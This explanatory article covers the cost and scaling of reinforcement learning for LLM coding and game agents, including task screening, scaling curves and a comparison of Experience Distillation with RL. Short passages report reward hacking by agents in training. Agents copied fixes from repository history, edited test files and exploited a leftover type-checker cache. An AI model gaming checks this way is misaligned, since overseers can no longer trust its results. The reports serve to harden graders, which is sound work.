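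Long rollouts also have to survive interruptions. DeepSeek generates them on GPUs that other work can reclaim at any time. In earlier versions of its system, the program running the agent's loop stopped with the GPU job while the sandbox kept running, and the trainer had to rebuild the rollout from a log of commands. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how the company moved the loop out of the GPU job so that a new job can reconnect and continue the rollout.

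Starting a sandbox usually takes a small share of the total time. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026), written by employees of the sandbox vendor Daytona, compared four kinds of infrastructure. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, but the projected worker time for a million rollouts of 150 steps varied by a factor of only 1.8. *Sandman* (2026) found that starting graders' sandboxes in advance shortened the wait for them but reserved more processor time, and its paired runs did not show that training became faster.

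Selecting training tasks can take more rollouts than a training run. Du's team began with 36,884 bug-repair tasks and removed those that were unsuitable or would not run reliably, which left 21,681. A model then attempted each remaining task four times, and the team kept the 2,699 tasks that it solved one to three times. These attempts took about 87,000 rollouts. A training run with eight rollouts per task in each of three passes took about 65,000, although the team used the same selected tasks for three runs.

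The screening helped because most tasks gave GRPO nothing to learn from. The screening model never solved 72.7% of the unscreened tasks and always solved 13.4%. Training on 951 tasks drawn at random from the unscreened pool left the agent's solve rate unchanged, while training on 951 tasks from the screened set raised it to 67.1%.

Graders need similar care. Before Du's team added defences, agents looked up the fix in the repository's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grader itself applied the correct patch, so even a wrong attempt could pass.

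### The price of a task

Besides sandboxes and GPUs, developers must pay for the tasks themselves. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training environments. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. A simulated copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A copy can support hundreds of tasks, so $300,000 spread over 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the price of each. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence.

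Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computation per task during RL. At that rate, training on 1,000 tasks would cost $2.4 million, compared with $0.2 million to $2 million to buy them. A flawed $200 task can therefore waste twelve times its price in computation. Interviewees most often named resistance to cheating as the quality that matters in a grader.

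Interviewees also wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time. A task is therefore useful for RL during only part of training, and an improving agent needs a steady supply of harder ones.

Developers can use the same environments to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. One interviewee said that a single good rollout is enough for this, whereas RL needs several attempts with different results. This makes fine-tuning more practical when good rollouts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. A startup founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer fine-tuning because a large-scale RL system is hard to set up.

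## How performance grows with more reinforcement learning compute

Every step of RL training needs new rollouts and more GPU time, so a developer deciding how long to train needs to know how much the pass rate is likely to rise. RL budgets have grown fast enough to make such forecasts valuable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. It puts the increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold, and describes a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

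Later disclosures come mostly from developers of coding agents. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1, with 20 times as much RL. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that this post-training used more compute than the model's pre-training. Cognition applied more RL to Kimi K3, which had already undergone extensive RL for coding, and *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points on each of four coding benchmarks. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes scaling agent RL to 3 trillion parameters and a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the state of post-training with that of pre-training in early 2023, because fewer and fewer groups have the resources for complete frontier post-training.

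### A curve for forecasting a training run

Khatri's team, from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for an RL recipe whose results they could predict. They called the result ScaleRL. Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on single-answer mathematics. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and the team fitted a curve to the average pass rate:

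$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain from $R_0$ to $A$. If it starts at 20% and its ceiling is 60%, it reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

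At $C=C_{\text{mid}}$, the fraction of the gain achieved is ½ for any $B$. At ten times that compute, it is $1/(1+0.1^B)$, which is 91% for $B=1$ and 76% for $B=0.5$.

| Compute | Share of the gain, $B=0.5$ | $B=1$ | $B=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |

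A lower $B$ spreads the gain over a wider range of compute. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times the compute when $B$ is 1 and 6,561 times when $B$ is 0.5.

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the actual pass rates followed the forecast closely. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout, also matched a forecast made at 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000. Three repeated runs of the recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another. However, the forecasts extended to only two to three times the compute used to fit them. They also depend on the recipe staying stable, and some of the alternatives the team tried broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

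### What raises the ceiling and what only adds speed

A higher score partway through training may mean only that a method learns faster, not that it will end up higher. In Khatri's experiments, using larger batches and raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens each slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Any test that gives RL a small training budget can therefore pick the wrong method.

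Numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect on the estimated performance ceiling. The copies of the model used for generation and training run on different software, and small mismatches between their token probabilities distort the ratio that corrects for samples generated with older weights. Computing the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities, in 32-bit precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

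The ceiling also depended on how the loss handled the ratio. With DAPO's loss, the model stops learning from some tokens once their ratio has moved too far. CISPO, the loss ScaleRL uses, caps large ratios but keeps those tokens in the update, and it reached a clearly higher ceiling.

Other choices mostly affected the speed of training. Sending new weights to the generating copies as soon as they were ready left less hardware idle, and training reached a similar ceiling sooner. Whether the trainer divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all made little difference. With the batch size fixed, using 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts per problem also barely changed the curve. However, the average pass rate in these runs ended near 0.6, so group size may still matter for agent tasks on which every attempt in a group fails.

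The distinction between choices that raise the performance ceiling and choices that speed up learning is not sharp. The team started from the finished recipe, undid one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached similar ceilings. After that much training, even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Llama-4 Scout. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 is therefore the fix's effect on a GRPO-like starting point, and other recipes may gain less.

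### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Most runs stop long before their ceiling becomes visible. The middle of the S-shaped curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so several groups fit a line there instead:

$$R(C)=R_{\text{ref}}+b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the pass rate at a chosen amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the pass rate by $b$. This trend must eventually fail because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

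Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear growth for a large commercial model. On the training tasks, both the pass rate and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly.

It is easier to study what determines the slope $b$ in small models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Each puzzle takes several turns, with the environment playing the opponent's moves, and the reward is 1 only if all the model's moves are right. Models with a lower pre-training loss performed better after the same amount of RL compute. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase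 in RL compute, so the slope depends partly on pre-training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

For a 20-million-parameter chess model, the share of compute that went to RL in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, starting RL early on a weak model was a poor use of compute.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a power law to the failure rate $L$ instead:

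$$\log L=-k\log C+E$$

If $k$ were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about 21% of the remaining failures, because $10^{-0.1}=0.79$. The group trained 63 models with up to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a single answer. Larger models had a higher $k$, but $k$ levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. A formula fitted to the models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn.

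In another experiment, with the total amount of training fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems 25 times worked about as well as using each problem once, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting. Each repetition needs new attempts, so reusing problems reduces the number of problems needed but not the number of rollouts. That could matter for agents, whose tasks can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each to buy.

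### How far the forecasts reach

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with the straight line. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice that of the fitted part.

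Within the first 200 steps, the two curves were often indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects began to level off, so the straight line overestimated its performance. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for the average across benchmarks, but not for coding and planning.

The fitted ceilings are especially unreliable. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the mathematics-only model went from 29.4% to 35.3% in 200 steps. The sigmoid fit put its ceiling at 100% and its midpoint at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the run. For the model trained on both subjects, the same data gave an estimated ceiling there of 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted steps, so the fit could not locate the ceiling.

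Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation for why such simple curves fit. In their mathematical model, RL mainly changes how often a language model chooses a valid strategy for a problem. If that probability stays within a limited range, both curves approximate the resulting pass rate, with errors of at most a few percentage points in their examples. The proof assumes a single training problem and a model that has already learned to carry out each strategy. It supports local forecasts, but not extrapolation across many orders of magnitude.

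### Ten thousand times the compute

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* extrapolates much further. It starts from OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy on AIME against RL compute and against inference compute, the compute the model uses to answer. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, or 10,000 times the compute where inference needs 100 times.

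In a later chart covering o1 and o3, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. That is 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase, which supports the slope of about 16.5 from the o1 chart.

Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two published estimates equate a 100-fold increase in training compute with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching one such step would take about a million times the RL compute.

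Poor returns did not matter much while RL used a small share of training compute. The table shows how total training compute changes when a developer runs ten times as much RL and keeps pre-training the same.

| RL compute before the increase | Total training compute grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 1.09 |
| 3.75%, as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1.33 |
| Equal to pre-training | 5.5 |
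| Ten times pre-training | 9.2 |

xAI's own chart suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. In the paper version of his essay, from November 2025, Ord allowed for one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from a further 10 or 100 times the RL compute, and expected cheap gains to end there. Frontier models have improved a great deal since. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents working in a command shell, Cognition lists 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Those scores do not separate the effect of RL from that of better pre-training, so they cannot settle whether the forecast was wrong.

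### Why the slope might be low

Ord linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information in each reward. A reader of the essay objected that low efficiency does not by itself make the slope shallow. Suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to learn the same amount. Then its curve is the pre-training curve with $C$ replaced by $C/10{,}000$. Since $\log(C/10{,}000)=\log C-4$, the curve moves four units to the right and its slope stays the same. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient relative to pre-training as training goes on.

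He accepted the point and suggested that longer rollouts might account for part of the slope. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, roughly one token per step, while each answer still earned a single reward. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is then half what it would be with answers of constant length. The effect is a little weaker here because answers started at 500 tokens, so the full 8,000 steps generate about 51 times as many tokens as the first 800, rather than 100 times.

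This explains a factor of two in the number of orders of magnitude, but Ord's comparison with pre-training needs a factor of three. The objector guessed that the true factor is between 1.5 and 2, partly because developers had increased compute much faster than they added good training tasks, which encourages overfitting. Developers could correct the imbalance as compute became the larger expense.

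If growing rollouts are the cause, limiting their length should help, but it may also lower the performance ceiling, since Khatri found that a higher length limit raised it. The effect may also be smaller for agents. In Luo and colleagues' bug-repair run, the average response grew about 2.5-fold, compared with 18-fold for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although the bug-repair run lasted only 60 steps.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of the argument, including that extra inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. It questions the factor of 10,000 because the evidence is a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. This objection is partly out of date because Ord's paper reproduces a version with relative numbers, confirming that both axes span a factor of 100.

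A better reason to doubt the projection is that the slope depends on the method. As Epoch AI points out, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's in Khatri's comparison, though at far less compute than OpenAI used. The slope also varied with the training data in the straight lines that Cheng's team fitted. The model trained on mathematics gained 13 points on AIME 2024 per tenfold increase in compute, and the modest change of adding coding problems raised the gain by about two thirds, to 22 points. OpenAI's 15 to 17 points lie between these two figures, so Ord's slope is plausible for this kind of benchmark. In the chess experiments, more pre-training also made the slope steeper. Projecting over six orders of magnitude means assuming that the method, training data and amount of pre-training all stay the same.

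The inference cost of reaching a given level of performance is also falling. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in those eight months. It estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

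### Curves for agents

Most of these curves come from single-answer mathematics. Khatri et al. leave multi-turn RL to future work, and the coding problems in Cheng's experiments also require a single answer. The chess puzzles involve several turns, but the models are tiny, the possible moves are few, and the first wrong move ends the attempt. An agent's compute curve also does not count the containers and other services its rollouts use.

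The evidence from agents is more limited and comes mostly from companies describing their own products. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that edits files, runs commands and searches a repository. The agent's average score on held-out tasks rose steadily throughout RL, as did its best score over several attempts at each task.

The second result matters for further training because a rising best score means that more tasks can contribute to later updates. However, the best score does not always rise. In the larger chess models, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly while the ordinary pass rate improved. Cheng's mathematics-trained model raised its pass rate on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems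 out of 30. On BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, this share rose from 34% to 51%.

Cursor's experiments with a real coding agent agree with the chess results on the link between pre-training and RL. The company gave a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each version through the same brief supervised fine-tuning and the same RL run. Versions with lower prediction loss before RL had higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps, though three points are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

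More compute also requires a supply of harder tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the agent began to solve most of its training problems during training. Cursor then selected and created harder tasks as training continued, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training has to rebuild it and is graded by the existing tests. Some of these tasks had shortcuts. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature by working out the format of a leftover cache from a Python type checker.

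## A direct comparison of sample cost: Experience Distillation against reinforcement learning

Scaling curves show how much an agent gains from more RL, but not whether another method could get the same gain from fewer rollouts. In July 2026, Gou and colleagues at Monash University and ByteDance Seed compared RL with a supervised method, Experience Distillation, on the same tasks and counted the environment samples each used. The tasks were 749 software repairs and six text-adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "go west" and earns points.

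### Collecting the experience

Experience Distillation begins with in-context learning. The agent attempts a task, gets feedback, and tries again with the record of its earlier attempts in its input. Its weights stay the same throughout. In the games, an attempt lasts up to 100 commands, and then the game restarts. The record for one game holds 6 to 12 attempts and about 84,000 tokens on average.

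In the software tasks, the repository does not reset between attempts, so the agent continues from the files it has already edited. In one task, a login library received several cookies as a single string and split it at every comma, including the comma inside expiry dates such as "Wed, 21 Oct". The agent first changed only how the library wrote cookies, and the verifier rejected the attempt. On its second attempt, the agent also changed how the library read them, and the verifier accepted the repair.

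For each software task, Experience Distillation ran 8 to 12 independent series of up to ten attempts. It kept only the series that reached an accepted repair after more than one attempt, then picked one at random. The sample count, about 53 rollouts per task, includes the exploration needed to find that series.

### Rewriting the recorded decisions

The next step is context distillation. A teacher copy of the model, with a digest of the experience in its input, writes a new decision for each recorded turn, including both the reasoning and the command. A student copy learns to write the same decisions without the digest. In the cookie example, the digest points the teacher to the reading code before it opens a file, and the student learns to go there without having seen the record.

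Instructing the teacher to reason at length before deciding made it much more useful. In Detective, one of the games, this raised the student's score from 50.7 to 71.8 out of 100 with the same number of teacher-written examples.

Training needs no new rollouts because of how the probability of a rollout factorises. It is a product of two kinds of term: the agent's probability of each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$, and the environment's probability of each response. Teacher and student act in the same environment, so the environment's terms cancel when one divides the two probabilities:

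$$\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{student}}(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_0}(a_t\mid h_t,E)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here $E$ is the experience, $\theta_0$ the starting weights and $\theta$ the student's weights. Only the agent's decisions remain, so the trainer can match them turn by turn without modelling the environment. Strictly, the average should run over the situations that the experienced teacher would reach, and finding those would take new rollouts. Gou and colleagues use the situations in the record instead and ask the teacher for one decision at each:

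$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{a'_t\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid h_t,E)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a'_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

This is the ordinary supervised loss with the teacher's decision $a'_t$ as the target. Training never executes that decision, so it needs no response from the environment. However, the student trains only on situations that the agent reached while collecting experience. For example, if no attempt got past a locked door, the training data contains nothing from the other side.

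Having the model generate the environment's responses, so that the teacher could play on for several turns, usually made results worse. In one generated continuation of the game Detective, the model wrote that the player could not dance in a closet, then awarded ten points for dancing. The teacher treated the points as real and tried singing next. Across five games, single decisions kept 83.8% of the benefit of having the experience in context, while two-decision continuations kept 57.3%. The exception was Acorncourt, where the longer continuations scored far higher.

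### Branch packing

A training example for turn 50 would have to include the 49 turns before it, all to train the student on one decision. Branch packing avoids this repetition by placing the teacher's decisions for a whole rollout in one sequence:

$$(o_0,\;a'_0,\;a_0,\;o_1,\;a'_1,\;a_1,\;o_2,\dots)$$

Each observation $o_t$ is followed by the teacher's decision $a'_t$, the action $a_t$ that the agent actually took, and the environment's response to $a_t$. Labels in the prompt distinguish the teacher's decisions from the agent's actions, and only the teacher's decisions enter the loss. This is an approximation because the context for each decision also includes the teacher's earlier decisions, which would be absent in a real rollout.

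In the games, packing replaced 4,096 separate examples with 128 sequences and cut the total time for writing and training by more than a factor of ten. The average score was 43.8 with packing and 43.1 without it.

### The scores and the samples behind them

The software column gives the average pass rate, and the game column the average percentage of each game's maximum score. Only the model in the second row had the experience in its input during the test.

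| Model | Software tasks | Rollouts per task | Games | Rollouts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 0 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Experience in context | 76.4% | 53 | 45.6 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the raw records | 8.0% | 53 | 17.8 | 7.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 53 | 43.8 | 7.8 |
| RL (PPO on software, GRPO on games) | 17.7% | 505 | 29.9 | 448 |

RL used 9.6 times as many rollouts on the software tasks and 57.2 times as many on the games, and still scored lower. To measure how much of the in-context benefit ended up in the weights, Gou and colleagues divide the gain from training by the gain from having the experience in context. For software this gives

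$$\frac{51.4-5.3}{76.4-5.3}=\frac{46.1}{71.1}=64.8\%$$

and for the games 93.4%. By the same measure PPO got 17% of the way and GRPO 42%.

On software tasks, much of the distilled model's shortfall is in reliability. Given ten tries per task, it solved 80.9% at least once, close to the 86.4% for the model that could read its record.

### Why RL needed so many rollouts

The tasks were hard for RL. Before training, the model solved only 31.9% of the software tasks in ten tries, so about two thirds of them would usually have given a policy gradient no success to reinforce. Du's team, whose bug-repair runs made no progress on unscreened tasks, had removed such tasks before training. Gou and colleagues instead kept records in which the agent succeeded only after a failure, which suits a method that learns from failed attempts.

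In ColorButton, a small puzzle that isolates the problem, the agent presses three coloured buttons in order and learns only at the end whether it chose the right one of 18 possible combinations. When the model already chose the right combination 60% of the time, GRPO with groups of 16 reached 100% within eight updates. When the model never chose it, eight updates with groups of 256 left the success rate at zero, because no rollout succeeded. An agent that remembers which combinations have failed needs at most 18 attempts.

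The results were similar in the games. Putting experience in context raised the Detective score from 31.3 to 90.8, but GRPO training left it near its starting level. In one scene, the game text states that the east is a dead end, yet the GRPO-trained model still proposed checking it. The distilled model went west and recalled that it had died at the restaurant there in earlier attempts.

### Why copying the raw record fails

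Fine-tuning on the raw records barely moved the software score and slightly lowered the game score. The agent itself produced the actions in these records, so only the choice of records adds information. Each software record ends in an accepted repair, whereas the game records include every attempt, good or bad.

The software records are also awkward to copy. One task was to fix a bug in MapStore2, a web mapping application, that stopped users from removing a map filter. The verifier rejected five attempts and accepted the sixth, which worked only because an edit from the fifth was still in the files. A student copying this record would learn to write five rejected repairs and then a sixth that is incomplete in a clean repository.

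The teacher writes its decisions knowing how the attempts turned out. In one of its sequences for MapStore2, it restated both parts of the accepted repair, although it also returned to two ideas that had already failed. The distilled model solved the task in all ten tries, while the model fine-tuned on raw records solved it in none. The team picked this and seven similar tasks because they show a sharp contrast, so these counts are weak evidence of how often such a contrast occurs.

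A stricter supervised baseline would train only on the finished repair, replayed from a clean repository. Gou and colleagues do not report such a baseline, so the 8.0% result is evidence against imitating trial and error but not against supervised fine-tuning in general.

### Forward and reverse KL

The training loss pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and there are two standard ways to measure the distance between them. Both are forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single token, with $T(v)$ the teacher's probability of token $v$ and $S(v)$ the student's:

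$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_v S(v)\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

Experience Distillation uses forward KL, estimated from text that the teacher writes. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives a low probability to tokens the teacher finds likely. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability and penalises the student for producing text the teacher is unlikely to write. Storing the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, instead of just the chosen one, takes far more memory and gave about the same scores.

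The difference between forward and reverse KL matters most for actions that the student almost never takes. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives how hard each loss pushes on a token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability. Suppose the teacher has played a game before and gives the right command a probability of 90%, the student gives it 1%, and there is only one alternative. Forward KL pushes the command's logit up with a strength of 0.89, and reverse KL with 0.067, about 13 times weaker. If the student gives the command only 0.01%, reverse KL's push is nearly 800 times weaker than forward KL's.

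Gou and colleagues tested the other common arrangement, on-policy distillation, on two games. The student writes the rollouts without the experience, and the teacher corrects each token using reverse KL. With the same amount of computation, on-policy distillation kept 9.1% of the in-context gain in Balances and 0.4% in Detective, while the default method kept 96.7% and 98.4%. They argue that a student without the experience rarely makes the decisions that the experience would have prompted, so the teacher's corrections seldom cover those decisions.

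That explanation fits the arithmetic above, but the test changed both who writes the text and which KL the loss uses. Piskorz and colleagues varied them separately on single-answer questions, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% accuracy regardless of which model wrote the text. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depended heavily on the learning rate, and worked better on the student's own text. Poor tuning could therefore partly explain the failure on the two games. The outputs also suggest this, because after on-policy distillation the model kept interrupting itself with "wait" and switching between commands.

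Another argument against copying the teacher's text is that the teacher's reasoning may depend on information the student will not have, as *EDGE* (2026) warns. In Detective, the distilled model writes "based on previous experience" even when its input contains none. This does no harm in a game it has played, but on a new task the same habit could lead the model to rely on memories that do not apply.

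Student-sampled training works well in some settings. *Distilling Visual Agents from Limited Interaction Experience* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a 27-billion-parameter teacher to train a 4-billion-parameter student agent that acts on images. Like Experience Distillation, it reused recorded histories and ran no new actions. With only four recorded rollouts, the student's success on navigation tasks rose from 49.2% to 82.1% when it wrote the responses and the teacher scored them, and to 74.2% when it copied the teacher's responses. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, success rose from 60.2% to 85.6% with the first method and to 76.2% with the second.

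This student already succeeded about half the time, so it often wrote good actions for the teacher to reinforce. The teacher contributed general skill, which the student partly had, whereas the Detective teacher had information about where the pistol is hidden. Coverage could explain both results, since a student's own text is useful training data when it sometimes contains what the teacher would do. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their main scores come from single training runs.

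### How fair the sample count is

Gou and colleagues count every rollout in each RL run, even those after its best score. On the software tasks this makes no difference, because PPO scored best at the end of its run, after 505 rollouts per task. On the games, GRPO peaked at 29.9 after 240 rollouts per game and ended at 26.0 after 448. Counting only the rollouts up to the peak reduces the ratio from 57 to about 31. However, GRPO's scores were erratic, so using its peak favors GRPO.

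Neither ratio compares the two methods at the same score, because RL never matched the distilled model's score. PPO was still improving when the run stopped, so we don't know how many samples it would need to reach 51.4%. It could need far more than 9.6 times as many as distillation, or fewer than that with a better RL recipe. Luo and colleagues' bug-repair agent reached a pass rate of 43% with RL, though on different tasks and from a higher starting point. Gou and colleagues used an unnamed in-house model for software and another for the games, so outside researchers cannot rerun either comparison with a stronger baseline.

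The choice of tasks may also bias the comparison. Each of the 749 tasks has a record in which repeated attempts ended in success. Gou and colleagues do not report how many candidate tasks they dropped for lack of such a record, or whether the 53 rollouts per task include rollouts on the dropped tasks.

The method also uses additional computation in place of some environment interaction. When the teacher wrote one sequence per recorded attempt, the student kept 31.8% of the in-context gain, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 28%. With sixteen sequences per attempt, the student kept the full 64.8%, and the teacher wrote 2.79 times as many tokens as the experience contained.

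That is probably still less than RL used. The average software record holds 82,400 tokens, and the eight records described in detail average about four attempts, which suggests roughly 20,000 tokens per attempt. On that assumption, PPO's 378,000 rollouts came to about 7.6 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for collecting the experience and writing the teacher's text. The estimate is crude because those eight records may not be typical.

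### Practised tasks and new ones

The agents scored 51.4% and 17.7% on the same 749 tasks they had trained on. For Experience Distillation, the record of each task already contained an accepted repair. The test therefore measures how well the student remembers solutions it has already worked out, which is useful for an assistant that sees the same repository or kind of request again. Developers usually run RL to improve an agent's ability to fix bugs it has never seen, which this test does not measure.

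Gou and colleagues tested this on 494 new software tasks. Some involved repositories or libraries that appeared in the experience but required a type of work that did not.

| Tasks | Before training | Experience Distillation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 749 practised tasks | 5.3% | 51.4% | 17.7% |
| 216 new tasks, familiar code | 4.5% | 8.8% | not tested |
| 278 new tasks, unfamiliar code | 4.7% | 8.9% | not tested |

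The pass rate on new tasks nearly doubled, but the gain was 4.2 points, compared with 46 on the practised tasks. The gain on new tasks was about the same whether or not the code was familiar, so the student probably picked up some general habits of repair rather than facts about particular repositories.

There is no RL result on the new tasks, so it is unclear which method teaches more general skill. PPO gained 12.4 points on the practised tasks. If a third of that gain had carried over to the new tasks, PPO would have matched Experience Distillation there. The saving in samples is therefore well supported only for practised tasks.

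The comparison with commercial models also needs caution. The distilled model averaged 43.8 on the six games, the same as Claude Opus 4.5, which had no practice, but this does not mean they are equally skilled at text adventures. The distilled model scored higher in Detective, 88.8 to 33.8, while Opus 4.5 scored higher in Inhumane, 79.6 to 36.6.

Zhou and colleagues tested on navigation tasks that were outside their training pool and that they had not looked at during development. Four recorded rollouts raised success from 45.8% to 76.7%, while training with fresh interaction on the same four tasks gave 79.6%. So a small amount of stored experience can improve performance on new tasks, at least when they resemble the old ones and a stronger model is available as the teacher. They did not compare these results with RL from a reward.

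### Repeating the cycle

An agent could collect experience, distil it into its weights, clear its input and start again. Gou and colleagues ran five such cycles on six games, with four rollouts per game in each cycle. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after 20 rollouts per game, less than a twentieth of the number GRPO used.

The starting score of 7.1 is puzzling because the same kind of test gave 18.5 in the main results. In the repeated run, Acorncourt replaced Enter, a game on which the untrained model does well. But the paper's scores for the six games in that run average 14.7 before training, so the swap accounts for only about a third of the difference. Gou and colleagues do not explain the rest. Measured from 14.7, the gain would be 32 points instead of 40. The final score is still impressive because it is higher than the average of about 40.6 that a single round of experience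 in context gives on these games.

Agents do not always keep improving over several rounds. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a similar loop with agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters that answer questions by searching the web. Most set-ups improved in the first round and then got worse, sometimes falling below the untrained model. A common cause was experience that described particular cases. Nearly 94% of those notes contained names or phrases from a single question, which help little with the next one. Gains from general strategies lasted longer.

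Their results also support training on teacher-written text over several rounds. After a single on-policy update, the student's rollouts grew from an average of 2.5 turns to 21.9, while the teacher's averaged 4.5. The setup that kept improving trained the student on the teacher's complete, successful rollouts and gave the teacher only the notes relevant to each step. Unlike Experience Distillation, this setup has to run the teacher's rollouts in the environment. According to an appendix, DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, also wrote the teacher's rollouts, so some of the stability may come from a stronger teacher.

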